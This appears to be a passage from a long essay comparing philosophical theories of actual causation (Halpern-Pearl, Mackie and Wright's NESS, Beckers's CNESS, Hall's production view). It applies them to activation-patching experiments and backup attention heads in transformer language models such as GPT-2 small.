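Halpern and Hitchcock reply to these cases by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are. In Halpern's summary, a situation can reveal a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

A situation in which nobody throws a rock is at least as normal as one in which two people do, so the rocks still count as causes. To test the needless antidote, we have to imagine coffee with poison and no antidote. The missing antidote makes this more normal than the actual situation and the poison makes it less normal, so neither situation is at least as normal as the other, and the antidote is not a cause. To test the case of the assassin who poisons coffee only when it contains an antidote, we have to imagine him poisoning it without one, which contradicts the story and which Halpern also considers abnormal.

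The normality requirement doesn't fix every fault in the 2005 definition. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, the 2005 definition makes the flip a cause of the train's arrival, because the flip would have mattered if the left track had been blocked. A blocked track is abnormal, so the normality requirement removes this result. Now suppose both tracks are blocked. The 2005 definition makes the flip a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train would have got through on the left if that track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the requirement doesn't remove this result. The 2015 definition avoids both results because it never changes the state of the tracks.

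A more general objection is that facts about causation shouldn't depend on what anyone regards as normal. McDonald argues that people who think causation is objective have reason to resist the proposal, and instead defends a rule about which models are suitable for analysing causes.

To use the proposal on a network, we would have to say what the default value of an activation is. There are several candidates:

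- Zero corresponds to the idea of an inactive part, but it may be far from a head's usual output.
- An average over many prompts is closer to what the head usually does. It depends on the prompts, however. A name-mover head's average over sentences about Mary and John may be quite different from its average over ordinary text.
- The value on an altered prompt is what noising already uses. This makes the default depend on which alternative the experimenter had in mind.
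- For a unit that is silent on most text, the most common value is a natural default, and researchers can measure it.

The last option comes closest to what Hall's distinction needs, and it separates BACKUP from the poisoned coffee. A backup that rarely acts is usually at 0, so holding B at 0 is normal, whereas poison in coffee is rare. However, this comparison is about normal values, and Halpern objects to the poisoning without an antidote because the assassin would be breaking his own rule. B also breaks its rule if it stays at 0 when A is off and R is on, so by that standard the test for A is abnormal too, and A is no longer a cause. The proposal therefore gives the right answer for BACKUP only if "normal" refers to values rather than rules. It gives no clear answer for a head that is active on most text and does different things in different contexts.

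### When preemption needs proof

Dyrkolbotn instead asks when we are entitled to say that something was *not* a cause. His principle of presumption is that a possible cause counts as a cause unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it.

He starts with the variables that a theory counts as causes. A putative cause is a variable that would pass the but-for test if we changed some of those causes, perhaps while holding other variables at their actual values. If the theory does not count a putative cause as a cause, it treats that variable as preempted. The principle then requires evidence for this. In every changed situation where the putative cause passes the test, some variable that the theory does not count as a cause must differ from its actual value.

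In BACKUP, R passes the but-for test when A is set to 0, but this also changes B, which is not a cause, from 0 to 1. B's actual value of 0 is the evidence that R was blocked. OR has no variable that provides such evidence, so we have no grounds for saying that either A or B preempted the other.

Dyrkolbotn argues that the 2015 definition violates this principle. In the example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one, though Julie could have given half a dose or nothing. Bob would have lived if Julie had given nothing, so Julie alone is a cause. AC3 then excludes any larger set that contains her, and Jane is not part of any cause, even though nothing in the model shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working.

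Whether Jane is part of a cause also depends on what Julie might have done. If Julie could only have given half a dose or a whole one, Bob would have died either way, given Jane's half. To save him, we have to change what both women did, so Jane becomes part of a cause. Similarly, in a network experiment, whether one head is part of a cause can depend on how the experimenter ablates another. Suppose that a large contribution from one head and a small one from another push a total past a threshold. If the experimenter replaces the large one with zero, that may be enough to change the result, and the small one is not part of a cause. If the experimenter replaces the large one with an average that is still fairly large, the small one may become part of a cause.

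The 2005 definition makes Jane a cause in both versions, but Dyrkolbotn describes a case that counts against it too. Jane gives Bob a full dose of poison, and June and Julie each give him a dose of antidote. Two doses of this antidote act like a dose of poison, and Bob dies. If either June or Julie had not given him hers, the other antidote would have worked and he would have lived. Jane's poison was as deadly as the two antidotes combined, but neither definition counts it as a cause. Bob's death depends on her poison only if we remove both antidotes. The 2005 definition then requires that he still die if we remove only one, but he would live. The same requirement correctly excluded the man who loaded a gun nobody fired.

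His principle is a sensible rule for backup heads. If a head can take over after an ablation, it is a putative cause. To call it idle, researchers need a measurement from the undamaged run that shows it was blocked. But the rule works only if the causal model contains the right variables. If researchers never measure B, they will count R as a cause by default.

### Sampling witnesses in language models

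Both definitions allow any set of witnesses that works, so a complete search has to consider a huge number of sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete even under the simpler 2015 definition, so no known method is fast in every case. GPT-2 small has 132 attention heads after the first layer, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ possible sets of witnesses when testing a first-layer head.

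In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, proposed taking an average over randomly chosen sets instead. They call it the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE. Let *a* be the original prompt and *a′* the altered one. *M* is a set of components that the experimenter changes, and *W* is a set of later components to hold fixed, or pin. The noising effect with witnesses is:

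NIE(*M*; *W*) = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*), *W*(*a*))

*M*(*a′*) means that the components in *M* take their values from the altered prompt, and *W*(*a*) means that the witnesses keep their values from the original prompt. The first term is simply the model's ordinary score. WISE is the average of this effect over a chosen distribution *p* of sets:

WISE = E[NIE(*M*; *W*)], with *M* and *W* drawn from *p*

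The same formula works with denoising in place of noising. With noising, the witnesses keep their actual values, as the 2015 definition requires.

The toy models show what each kind of sampling adds. In BACKUP, we can add an irrelevant component N and noise two of A, B and N at a time.

| Components changed | Drop in Y, nothing pinned | Drop in Y, B pinned when it is outside the set |
|---|---|---|
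| A and N | 0 | 1 |
| B and N | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe one way to score a component, which is to subtract the average effect of the sets that don't contain it from the average effect of the sets that do. With nothing pinned, A and B both score 0.5. Changing sets of components has revealed the redundancy, but it gives the dormant backup as much credit as the component that produced the output. When B is pinned, A scores 1 and B scores −0.5, the same as N. Distinguishing preemption from overdetermination here therefore requires the witnesses as well as the sets.

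Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a reversal of this kind on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Without witnesses, the backup heads score 0.74 and the name-mover heads 0.14. With witnesses, the backup heads score 0.60 and the name movers 1.16. They say this recovers the intuitive result that the name movers are primary.

The low score of 0.14 fits the idea that something compensates when the name movers are removed, and that pinning prevents this. But unlike B, which scores zero when an experimenter changes it alone, the backups lowered the score by 0.74 when they were changed with the name movers still in place. If the effect is the exact logit difference, the backups pass the but-for test, and anything that passes it is a cause under both definitions. The definitions only sort things into causes, parts of causes and the rest, so they don't rank name movers above backups. That ranking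 comes from the averaging, and because the scores are also averages over prompts, they don't identify the actual cause on any one prompt.

### Does pinning help to find circuits?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built a method called JuntaLearner, which uses set effects to rank all the heads in a model. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, measures the effect of changing each set, and makes heads from high-scoring sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large and become smaller. The researchers tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave each circuit three scores:

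- "Faithfulness" measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit keeps its original values.
- "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the experimenter changes the circuit and leaves everything else to respond.
- "Net" is the kill score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

All three give extra weight to small circuits.

With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for kill, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for net. Noising heads one at a time and ranking them by their signed effects gave 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. This comparison does not test the use of witnesses, because none of the three configurations holds any fixed.

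The researchers fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate the effect of pinning. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. The changes below are in standard deviations of the estimate, so a value of −0.6 is well within the range of uncertainty.

| Model | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
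| GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

On Qwen3, configurations with pinned witnesses had the best net score on all five tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but did not investigate this. Compared with training on single heads, training on progressively smaller sets improved all three scores on every model, but only by 0.4 to 0.9 of the same units.

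These results are weak evidence against the Halpern-Pearl definitions, which require only that *some* choice of witnesses reveals the dependence. Pinning everything is just one choice, and often a bad one. For instance, the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers, so pinning the name movers removes most of the S-inhibition heads' influence, even though these heads would still count as causes with no witnesses. Pinning every later head could therefore lower all the scores and push early heads down the ranking.

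Including parts that are not actual causes can also raise a circuit's kill score, because the experimenter holds no other parts fixed when measuring it. In BACKUP, a circuit that contains only A has a kill score of 0, since B takes over. Adding B raises the score to 1, even though B did nothing on the original prompt. A method that correctly identified A as the only cause would get the worst possible kill score but perfect faithfulness.

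## The view that a cause is a needed part of a sufficient set

All the tests so far involve removing a candidate cause and checking whether the outcome changes. An older approach is to identify which of the conditions present were enough to bring about the outcome. Two rocks that arrive together then pose little difficulty, because each was enough on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), theories of this family became less popular among philosophers after Lewis criticised them in 1973. Lawyers continued to use one version because they found it useful.

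### Mackie's short circuit

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The set includes the presence of flammable material and negative conditions, such as the absence of a sprinkler in the right place. The experts don't think the short circuit was sufficient by itself, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. They also don't think it was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

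In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other members of A's set, and Y for all the other sets that would have produced P. The experts can know that A fits this pattern without being able to list everything in X and Y. Mackie also allows simpler cases, in which A is sufficient without X or there is no other sufficient set.

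For A to have caused P on a particular occasion, both A and X must have been present. Mackie adds that every alternative in Y must have been absent, unless it also contains A. This rules out both candidate causes in OR, because each is an alternative to the other and both are present. Mackie accepts this result. When lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the straw, he thinks we would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. In his view, the ordinary concept of a cause doesn't settle such cases, and we are free to extend it so that each counts as a cause.

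Mackie is more confident about preemption. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their boss would have sent other people if they had not. Let A be what Smith and Jones did, X the circumstances that let them succeed, and Z the circumstances that would have let the replacements succeed. He reasons that "A and X" was present, while the alternative, "Z without A", was not, so A is the cause.

This reasoning has a gap, because X and Z together are also sufficient. When both are present, the crime happens by one route if A is present and by the other if A is absent. That set was present and does not contain A, so A fails Mackie's last requirement. BACKUP has the same problem in a simpler form, with R in place of Z.

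### Two fires and one house

Suppose two people carelessly start fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the damage, so the owner could recover nothing from either. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic*, report that a few courts accept this result, but many treat each fire as a cause because it was enough by itself. In 1927, a Wisconsin court did so in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*.

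Wright and Puppe also examine attempts to rescue the but-for test. One is to describe the damage more fully, as destruction *by two fires*, which would not have happened without both. But describing an injury as an injury to someone wearing a hat would likewise make the hat a cause. Another is to remove both fires together. This lets in irrelevant conditions, since almost anything passes if we group it with a real cause, and it cannot distinguish two merging fires from a fire with a backup. Researchers who ablate heads in groups have the same difficulty. In BACKUP, removing A and R together reduces Y to 0, even though R did nothing. Phrases such as "substantial factor", which many courts use, only restate the conclusion that something was a cause.

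In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) built on the work of Mackie and the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré to propose a different test, known as NESS. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) judged Wright's work the most influential of its time on the subject.

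The NESS condition drops Mackie's requirement that the alternatives be absent. Each fire, together with oxygen, fuel and a house, was enough without the other fire, so each is a cause. Wright calls this necessity weak because the element only has to be necessary for its own set to be sufficient, however many other sufficient sets were present.

In OR, the set containing only A = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1, but the empty set left after removing A = 1 is not. So A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. Schaffer and the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition also count each as a cause in its own right, whereas Halpern's 2015 version counts each as only part of a cause.

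### What counts as sufficient

The plain test gives the wrong result in BACKUP, for the reason Lewis gave against regularity theories. R = 1 guarantees that Y = 1 whatever the value of A, so R passes the test just as A does.

C in SPLIT is a stranger case. It is the copy of A's output that only the backup reads, so all it does is keep the backup off. It still passes, because we can infer its cause from it and then reason forward by another route. If C is 1, then A must be 1, so the other copy, D, must be 1, and therefore Y must be 1. Something similar could happen with a head that reliably carries "Mary" but whose output no later component uses. We could predict the model's answer perfectly from what the head carries, though the head contributes nothing to it.

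Wright answers that the set must be *causally* sufficient. A causal law runs from conditions to a result, not backwards, and every condition in it must actually have been fulfilled. Wright and Puppe illustrate this with a victim who swallows a lethal poison that has no antidote but is beheaded before the poison can kill. The poison guaranteed death within hours, but only the conditions for death by beheading were all fulfilled.

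This view may be circular, since it explains causes by appeal to causal laws. The worry is less serious for a network than for a poisoning, because the architecture fixes which components can take input from which, and the trained weights fix what each one computes from its inputs. We can therefore know the direction of the laws without first working out what caused what.

### A chain of actual values

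Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, turns Wright's idea into a definition for structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's own rule produces it whatever values the remaining variables take. C = c is then a *direct* NESS cause of E = e if there are some other conditions W such that:

- C = c and the conditions in W all actually hold;
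- together they are sufficient for E = e;
- the conditions in W are not sufficient without C = c.

Something is a NESS cause of an effect if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to that effect. Every link must have actually happened, so a route that was never used cannot form such a chain.

In BACKUP, A is a direct cause of Y, since A = 1 is enough to make Y 1 under the rule "A or B", whatever B is. R is not in that rule, so it could only act through B, which was 0. But R = 1 is never needed to make B 0, because it pushes B toward 1, and B = 0 is not needed to make Y 1. R is therefore not a cause. As with the Halpern-Pearl definitions, this works only if the model includes B.

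If causation can pass along a chain of direct causes, the boulder again counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, because it directly causes the ducking and the ducking directly causes the survival. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition and calls the result CNESS. It requires that C = c cause the effect along some path of variables, and that some other value of C would not have caused the same effect along that path or any path made up of only some of its variables.

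Without the boulder, the hiker would survive by a path with no intermediate variables. Such a path counts as part of every path, so the boulder fails the test. In BACKUP, A = 1 causes Y directly, while A = 0 would have caused it through B, which is not on the direct path, so A passes. A also passes in SPLIT, where the actual path runs through D and the alternative runs through C and B. Lewis's chain-based account could not distinguish SPLIT from the boulder case, and an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens did not count A as a cause in BACKUP.

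| Case | Candidate cause | Plain test | Chain of direct NESS causes | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A or B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| BACKUP | A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| BACKUP | R | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SPLIT | C | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Hiker | Boulder | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The result for the hiker depends on which variables the model includes. If we add one for whether the boulder reaches the spot where she stands, removing the boulder saves her through that variable, which is not on the path through ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause again. Adding this variable also changed the result under the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

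CNESS also counts the needless antidote as a cause of survival, since that case has the same equations as OR.

NESS does better in at least one case. In the earlier example of the two guns, suppose the third man shoots only *because* the second doesn't. The first man's loading of the second man's gun is now a cause under the 2005 definition, as Beckers points out for equations of this form, and it is part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. It is not a NESS cause, because the second man never fired the shot that would have completed its sufficient set. In a network, the loader would be a head that feeds an inactive component, while another component acts because that one is inactive. It seems right not to count such a head as a cause.

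### Inference in place of removal

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther develop a related approach based on inference. We suspend judgement about whether the cause and the effect occurred, and about any other facts that would settle this, but keep the laws. We then suppose that the cause occurred and see whether the effect follows. They call their latest version "epochetic", from the Greek word for suspending judgement. In OR, we suspend judgement about A, B and Y, suppose that A is 1, and can infer that Y is 1. B passes the same test, and we never have to imagine either of them absent.

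To handle preemption, the view must restrict which inferences count. If inferences must run forwards and only through things that actually happened, R again does not count as a cause, because the step from R to Y would need B to be 1.

Andreas and Günther (2025), in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, object to holding other variables fixed. Under such a theory, we find that Suzy broke the window by imagining that she never threw and that Billy's rock still failed to arrive. This combination is causally impossible, because only her rock could have stopped his. If we may imagine that, it is hard to see why we may not also imagine that the boulder rolled at the hiker even though nothing dislodged it. The objection is fair in the window case but has less force for networks, where an experimenter can remove A and hold B at 0 in the same run, although the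 unmodified model would never produce that state.

Philosophers dispute whether Andreas and Günther's theory is a separate kind of theory. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, proves that one of their definitions is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one, and offers a fully counterfactual theory that agrees with theirs on the cases they discuss. *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) gives counterexamples in which another of their definitions counts something as a cause even though it is not causally upstream of the effect. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, counts seven of their definitions in seven papers. Andreas and Günther had sorted these definitions into three competing types, but Beckers argues that the latest belongs to all three.

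The approaches differ even less in an experiment. A network cannot run unless every activation has a value, so the closest we can come to suspending judgement about B is to try many values of B and check whether Y follows from A every time.

### What denoising tests

Of the standard network experiments, denoising most resembles these theories, because it tests whether restoring one component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Both A and B pass this test in OR, as they should. But a denoising score differs from the NESS condition in several ways.

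If restoring a component brings the behaviour back, the component was enough together with everything the two prompts have in common. On the indirect-object task, the altered prompt has different names but the same grammar, so whatever the model does with the grammar is still in place. Mackie calls this kind of shared background the causal field. Radiation cannot explain why one man developed skin cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. Similarly, a head with the same output on both prompts scores zero, however much the behaviour depends on it. Changing the altered prompt changes the field, and so may change which heads count as causes.

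Strict sufficiency also requires the effect to occur whatever the components outside the set do. Denoising tests only the values those components take on the altered prompts. A head that restores "Mary" with those values might fail to do so with others, for example if another head raises the score for "John" more.

Denoising one component at a time also misses causes that work only together. Each of these is a NESS cause, because it is a necessary element of the set that contains them all. To test the NESS condition properly, an experimenter would have to restore a set of components, check that the behaviour returns, then remove the candidate from the set and check that the behaviour disappears. There are far too many sets to try them all.

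Lastly, denoising counts R as a cause in BACKUP through a route, via B, that the model did not use on the original prompt. Beckers's definition suggests fixing this by holding B at its original value of 0 while restoring R. Y then stays at 0, whereas restoring A still turns it on. Real activations vary continuously and will rarely match their original values exactly in the altered run, so researchers would have to decide how much they can differ before the route counts as a different one.

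### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Noising is good at finding what was needed and denoising at finding what was enough, so it makes sense to run both and compare the results. Chen and colleagues do this for connections in which one component (the sender) passes its output to another (the receiver), and sort them into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, any one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver gets the sum of what arrives, which may come from only one sender.

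They build each gate in a one-layer transformer with two heads. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one outputs 1.5. The final layer applies a function to the sum of the heads' outputs, *x*. The function is max(0, *x* − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) for OR, and max(0, *x*) for ADDER.

| Gate | Output with both heads on | With one head on | With both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
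| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising one head takes the model from the first column of outputs to the second, so it shows no effect in the OR gate. Denoising one head takes the model from the last column to the middle one, so it shows no effect in the AND gate. Both show an effect in the ADDER gate.

The toy OR gate also shows how three common search methods fail under noising. ACDC, which removes connections one after another, keeps only the head it tests last. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all connections at once, also keeps only one head, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. EAP, which estimates every effect from the slope of the output, finds neither head, because the OR function is flat when both heads are on.

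Chen and colleagues use the gates to work out the smallest circuits that meet two common standards, faithfulness and completeness. *Faithful* has the same meaning here as it did for JuntaLearner. A circuit is *complete* if removing it destroys the behaviour, and the kill score measures this.

| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit contains | Smallest complete circuit contains |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All its connections | Any one connection |
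| OR | Any one connection | All its connections |
| ADDER | All its connections | All its connections |

For an effect that either occurs or doesn't, a smallest faithful circuit is much like one of Wright's sufficient sets with no unneeded members. Anything that belongs to at least one such set is a NESS cause, so a researcher who finds only one faithful circuit may miss some of the causes. A smallest complete circuit is closer to a cause in Halpern's 2015 sense, which is a minimal set whose change undoes the effect.

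In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They class a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked these labels on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

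The researchers also searched with the noising and denoising scores combined. On the indirect-object task and two others, removing the combined circuits damaged the behaviour more than removing noising circuits of the same size, as expected if noising leaves out part of each OR gate. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and varied less across random seeds. With 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, EdgePruning's noising circuits differed from one another by about 90 more connections, on average, than its combined circuits did. The gap was only about 5 for EAP, which finds no OR connections by noising and so doesn't select arbitrarily among them.

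How common each gate is depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections and few of the other two. EAP found relatively few OR connections. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EdgePruning and EAP favouring connections with large individual effects, which makes them more likely to miss gates that share one effect among several connections.

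ADDER gates contributed most to the output by a clear margin, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. A gate's contribution was measured as the change in KL divergence when the whole gate was replaced. If the result holds more widely, sums matter more than AND or OR gates, and whether one input to a sum counts as a cause matters more than whether A counts as a cause in an OR gate.

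The counts are less reliable than the contributions. The researchers match the noising and denoising circuits in size, because otherwise many ADDER connections would be mislabeled. But when two sets are the same size, each has the same number of items not found in the other. Exact matching would therefore produce equal numbers of AND and OR connections in any model, so their near-equality under ACDC is not evidence about GPT-2 small.

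### Is an OR connection overdetermined?

An OR label means that a connection scored above a cutoff in denoising and below it in noising. Suppose a receiver's effect on the output is 0 with neither of two senders, 0.6 with only one, and 1 with both. Noising one sender lowers the effect by 0.4, and denoising one raises it by 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, both connections are labelled OR, even though removing either one reduces the effect by 40 per cent. With a cutoff of 0.3, both are labelled ADDER.

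Comparing one removal with two partly protects against this, but KL divergence makes the comparison harder to interpret. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Removing two equal contributions to a plain sum therefore produces about four times as much divergence as removing one, which can make the sum look more redundant than it is.

A dormant backup can also earn the label. Because Chen and colleagues corrupt single connections and not whole components, their method treats BACKUP differently from an ordinary ablation. When an experimenter corrupts only the connection from A to Y, B still receives A's true value and stays off, so Y falls to 0. Testing each connection separately gives these scores:

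| Model | Connection | Noising score | Denoising score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A to Y | 0 | 1 | OR |
| OR | B to Y | 0 | 1 | OR |
| BACKUP | A to Y | 1 | 1 | ADDER |
| BACKUP | A to B | 0 | 0 | None |
| BACKUP | R to B | 0 | 1 | OR |
| BACKUP | B to Y | 0 | 0 | None |

This is better than removing whole components, which has the same effect on Y in both models. In OR, both connections into Y have the OR label. In BACKUP, the only OR connection runs from R into a component that did nothing on the original prompt. So the OR label alone does not show that a connection is overdetermined, but the arrangement of labels can help.

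The circuits that Chen and colleagues draw for the indirect-object task contain plausible examples of both. Several heads that detect the repeated name have OR connections into an S-inhibition head, which could be real overdetermination. Several S-inhibition heads also have OR connections into a backup name-mover head. Even if any one of those inputs is enough to activate the backup head, they overdetermine the model's answer only if the backup head was contributing to it.

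To establish overdetermination, researchers would need to find two OR connections into the same receiver, show that either one alone drives it nearly to its full effect, and confirm that the receiver and both senders were active on the original prompt. They would also need to show that removing one sender doesn't make the other more active. This last condition always holds for two heads in the same layer, because neither receives the other's output.

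## The view that a cause is what actually produced the output

In the actual run of BACKUP, A is active, its output reaches Y, and the backup stays off. It is natural to think that these facts are enough to make A the cause. On this view, causing something means producing it, whether or not it would have happened anyway.

### Production and dependence

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argues that people use "cause" for two different relations, dependence and production. He equates dependence with passing the but-for test. The two relations usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. In the staggered story, however, Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering doesn't depend on it.

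Hall thinks that three principles hold for production and fail for dependence:

- **Transitivity:** if one event produces a second and the second produces a third, then the first produces the third.
- **Locality:** a series of intermediate events, with no gaps in space or time, connects a producer to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness:** whether one event produces another depends on the events that lead to the effect and on the laws of nature, not on whatever else is going on.

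Dependence, unlike production, allows omissions to be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it.

Intrinsicness provides the best argument for the view. If Billy had stayed at home, Suzy's throw would clearly have broken the bottle. When he does throw, her rock follows almost the same path and hits the bottle in the same way, so it is hard to see how his rock could stop her throw from being a cause. Hall credits Steve Yablo with a version in which Billy's rock has sensors and its own propulsion. If Suzy's rock had deviated at all, Billy's would have shattered the bottle in exactly the same way at the same moment. Nothing about the shattering, including its timing, depends on Suzy's throw, but she still broke the bottle.

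The same argument works for BACKUP. If R is 0, A is a but-for cause of Y, because nothing else could turn Y on. Changing R to 1 leaves A at 1, B at 0 and Y at 1. Nothing has changed between A and Y, so A should still be a cause.

### How to identify a producer

Hall tentatively defines production as follows. A set of events at one time is *sufficient* for a later effect if the effect would still have occurred had those been the only events at that time. The set is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the simplest cases, each moment before the effect has only one minimally sufficient set, and the members of that set are the producers. Hall also requires the sets at different times to fit together into a single history.

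In more complicated cases, we look for a simple case with matching events. An event is a producer in the actual case if its match is a producer in the simple one. An event also counts as a producer if a chain of producers links it to the effect.

BACKUP is not a simple case, because either A or R alone would have been enough for Y. Removing R leaves a simple case in which A leads directly to Y. The actual run contains the same events, so A is a producer. Removing A leaves a case in which R leads to Y through B's firing. This doesn't match the actual run, where B didn't fire, so R is not a producer. In OR, removing either input leaves a simple case that matches the actual run, so A and B are both producers.

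This method still depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, and Hall doesn't mind if people call it counterfactual. But unlike the but-for test, which removes only the candidate cause, Hall's method keeps the candidate and removes other things. In that respect it resembles denoising.

The definition also distinguishes cases that have the same equations. The needless antidote and the simultaneous rocks both have the structure of OR, but Hall's sets contain only events that happened, and the absence of poison is not an event. Each rock helped to produce the shattering, but the antidote did not produce the victim's survival, because he was alive beforehand and would have survived with neither poison nor antidote.

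### Conserved quantities

Hall's definition doesn't specify what passes from a producer to its effect. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe tried to identify it by studying causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes the main task as distinguishing real causal processes, such as a billiard ball rolling across a table, from pseudo-processes, such as a moving shadow or spot of light. Salmon (1994) complained that Bertrand Russell's earlier theory of "causal lines" did not draw this distinction carefully.

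Salmon originally held that a process is causal if it can carry a mark. If we scratch a billiard ball, the scratch travels with it. If we hold a piece of red glass against a wall as a spot of light sweeps across, the spot turns red at the glass but doesn't stay red. As Dowe explains in *Causality and Conserved Quantities* (1995), Salmon later replaced this test with the transmission of an invariant quantity. By 1997, Salmon had given up both ideas and accepted a theory close to Dowe's, though they still disagreed about transmission. In a conserved-quantity theory, a causal process possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, and processes interact by exchanging it. Suzy's rock, unlike Billy's, gives momentum to the bottle.

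Mueller left open what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. The best candidate is probably whatever a head adds to the residual stream, because the final stream is a sum. That makes the stream a reliable account of its own contents, but it doesn't make them conserved:

- A billiard ball loses the momentum that it passes on. When a head copies "Mary" from an earlier position, that position keeps everything it had.
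- A later component can write the opposite of an earlier vector. Both writes then appear in the record, although their sum is zero. GPT-2 small's two negative name movers partly oppose the right answer in this way.
- The model rescales the stream before it computes the logits. Suppose two heads would each add 2 to the logit of "Mary". If an unrelated component writes a vector large enough to double the spread of values in the stream, each head adds only 1.

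Rescaling is a problem for intrinsicness because a bystander changes the size of each head's contribution. But rescaling divides both contributions by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that neither of these theories is really new, because the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory and the conserved-quantity theory to an earlier physicalist theory by David Fair. His criticism of the mark theory applies well to networks. Marking a head's output means changing it and checking whether the change persists, which researchers already do in noising and denoising. As for physical quantities, we would learn almost nothing about which head supplied "Mary" from the energy use of the chip that runs GPT-2 small, because the chip does the same multiplications for a dormant head as for an active one.

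We can still say that each head wrote a particular vector on a particular run, which researchers can record without removing anything. If two heads both wrote "Mary", both contributed, even if either alone would have been enough. A dormant backup head also writes something, because its attention weights always add up to 1, but what it writes does not favour "Mary" over "John". Measuring each head's contribution to the logits has pitfalls, but it at least distinguishes an active head from an idle one.

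### Double prevention

The view is harder to defend when a cause works by stopping something that would have prevented the effect. In Hall's example, Suzy is a bomber pilot and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles away from her, and Suzy bombs her target without noticing. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no series of events connects the shot to the bomber. Hall reports that people disagree about whether the shot was a cause.

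He adds that the enemy pilot was waiting for orders. The bombing depends on Billy's shot if the base was going to tell the pilot to attack the nearest target, but not if it was going to call him home. The shot, the crash and the bombing are the same in both versions, so the dependence comes from plans that nobody carried out. Hall concludes that the bombing depends on the shot but that the shot did not help to produce it.

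A toy model of the indirect-object task can have the same structure:

- **STEER:** N = 1, T = 1, S = 1, J = T and not S, and Y = N and not J.

N is a name mover's access to "Mary", T is whatever would draw its attention to "John", and J is that attention. S is the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and Y is the answer "Mary". Removing S turns J on and Y off, so S passes the but-for test. But N would have been enough for Y if neither T nor S had been active, so the minimally sufficient set contains only N.

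| Model | Candidate | But-for test | Hall's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A or B | Fails | Producer |
| BACKUP | A | Fails | Producer |
| BACKUP | R | Fails | Not a producer |
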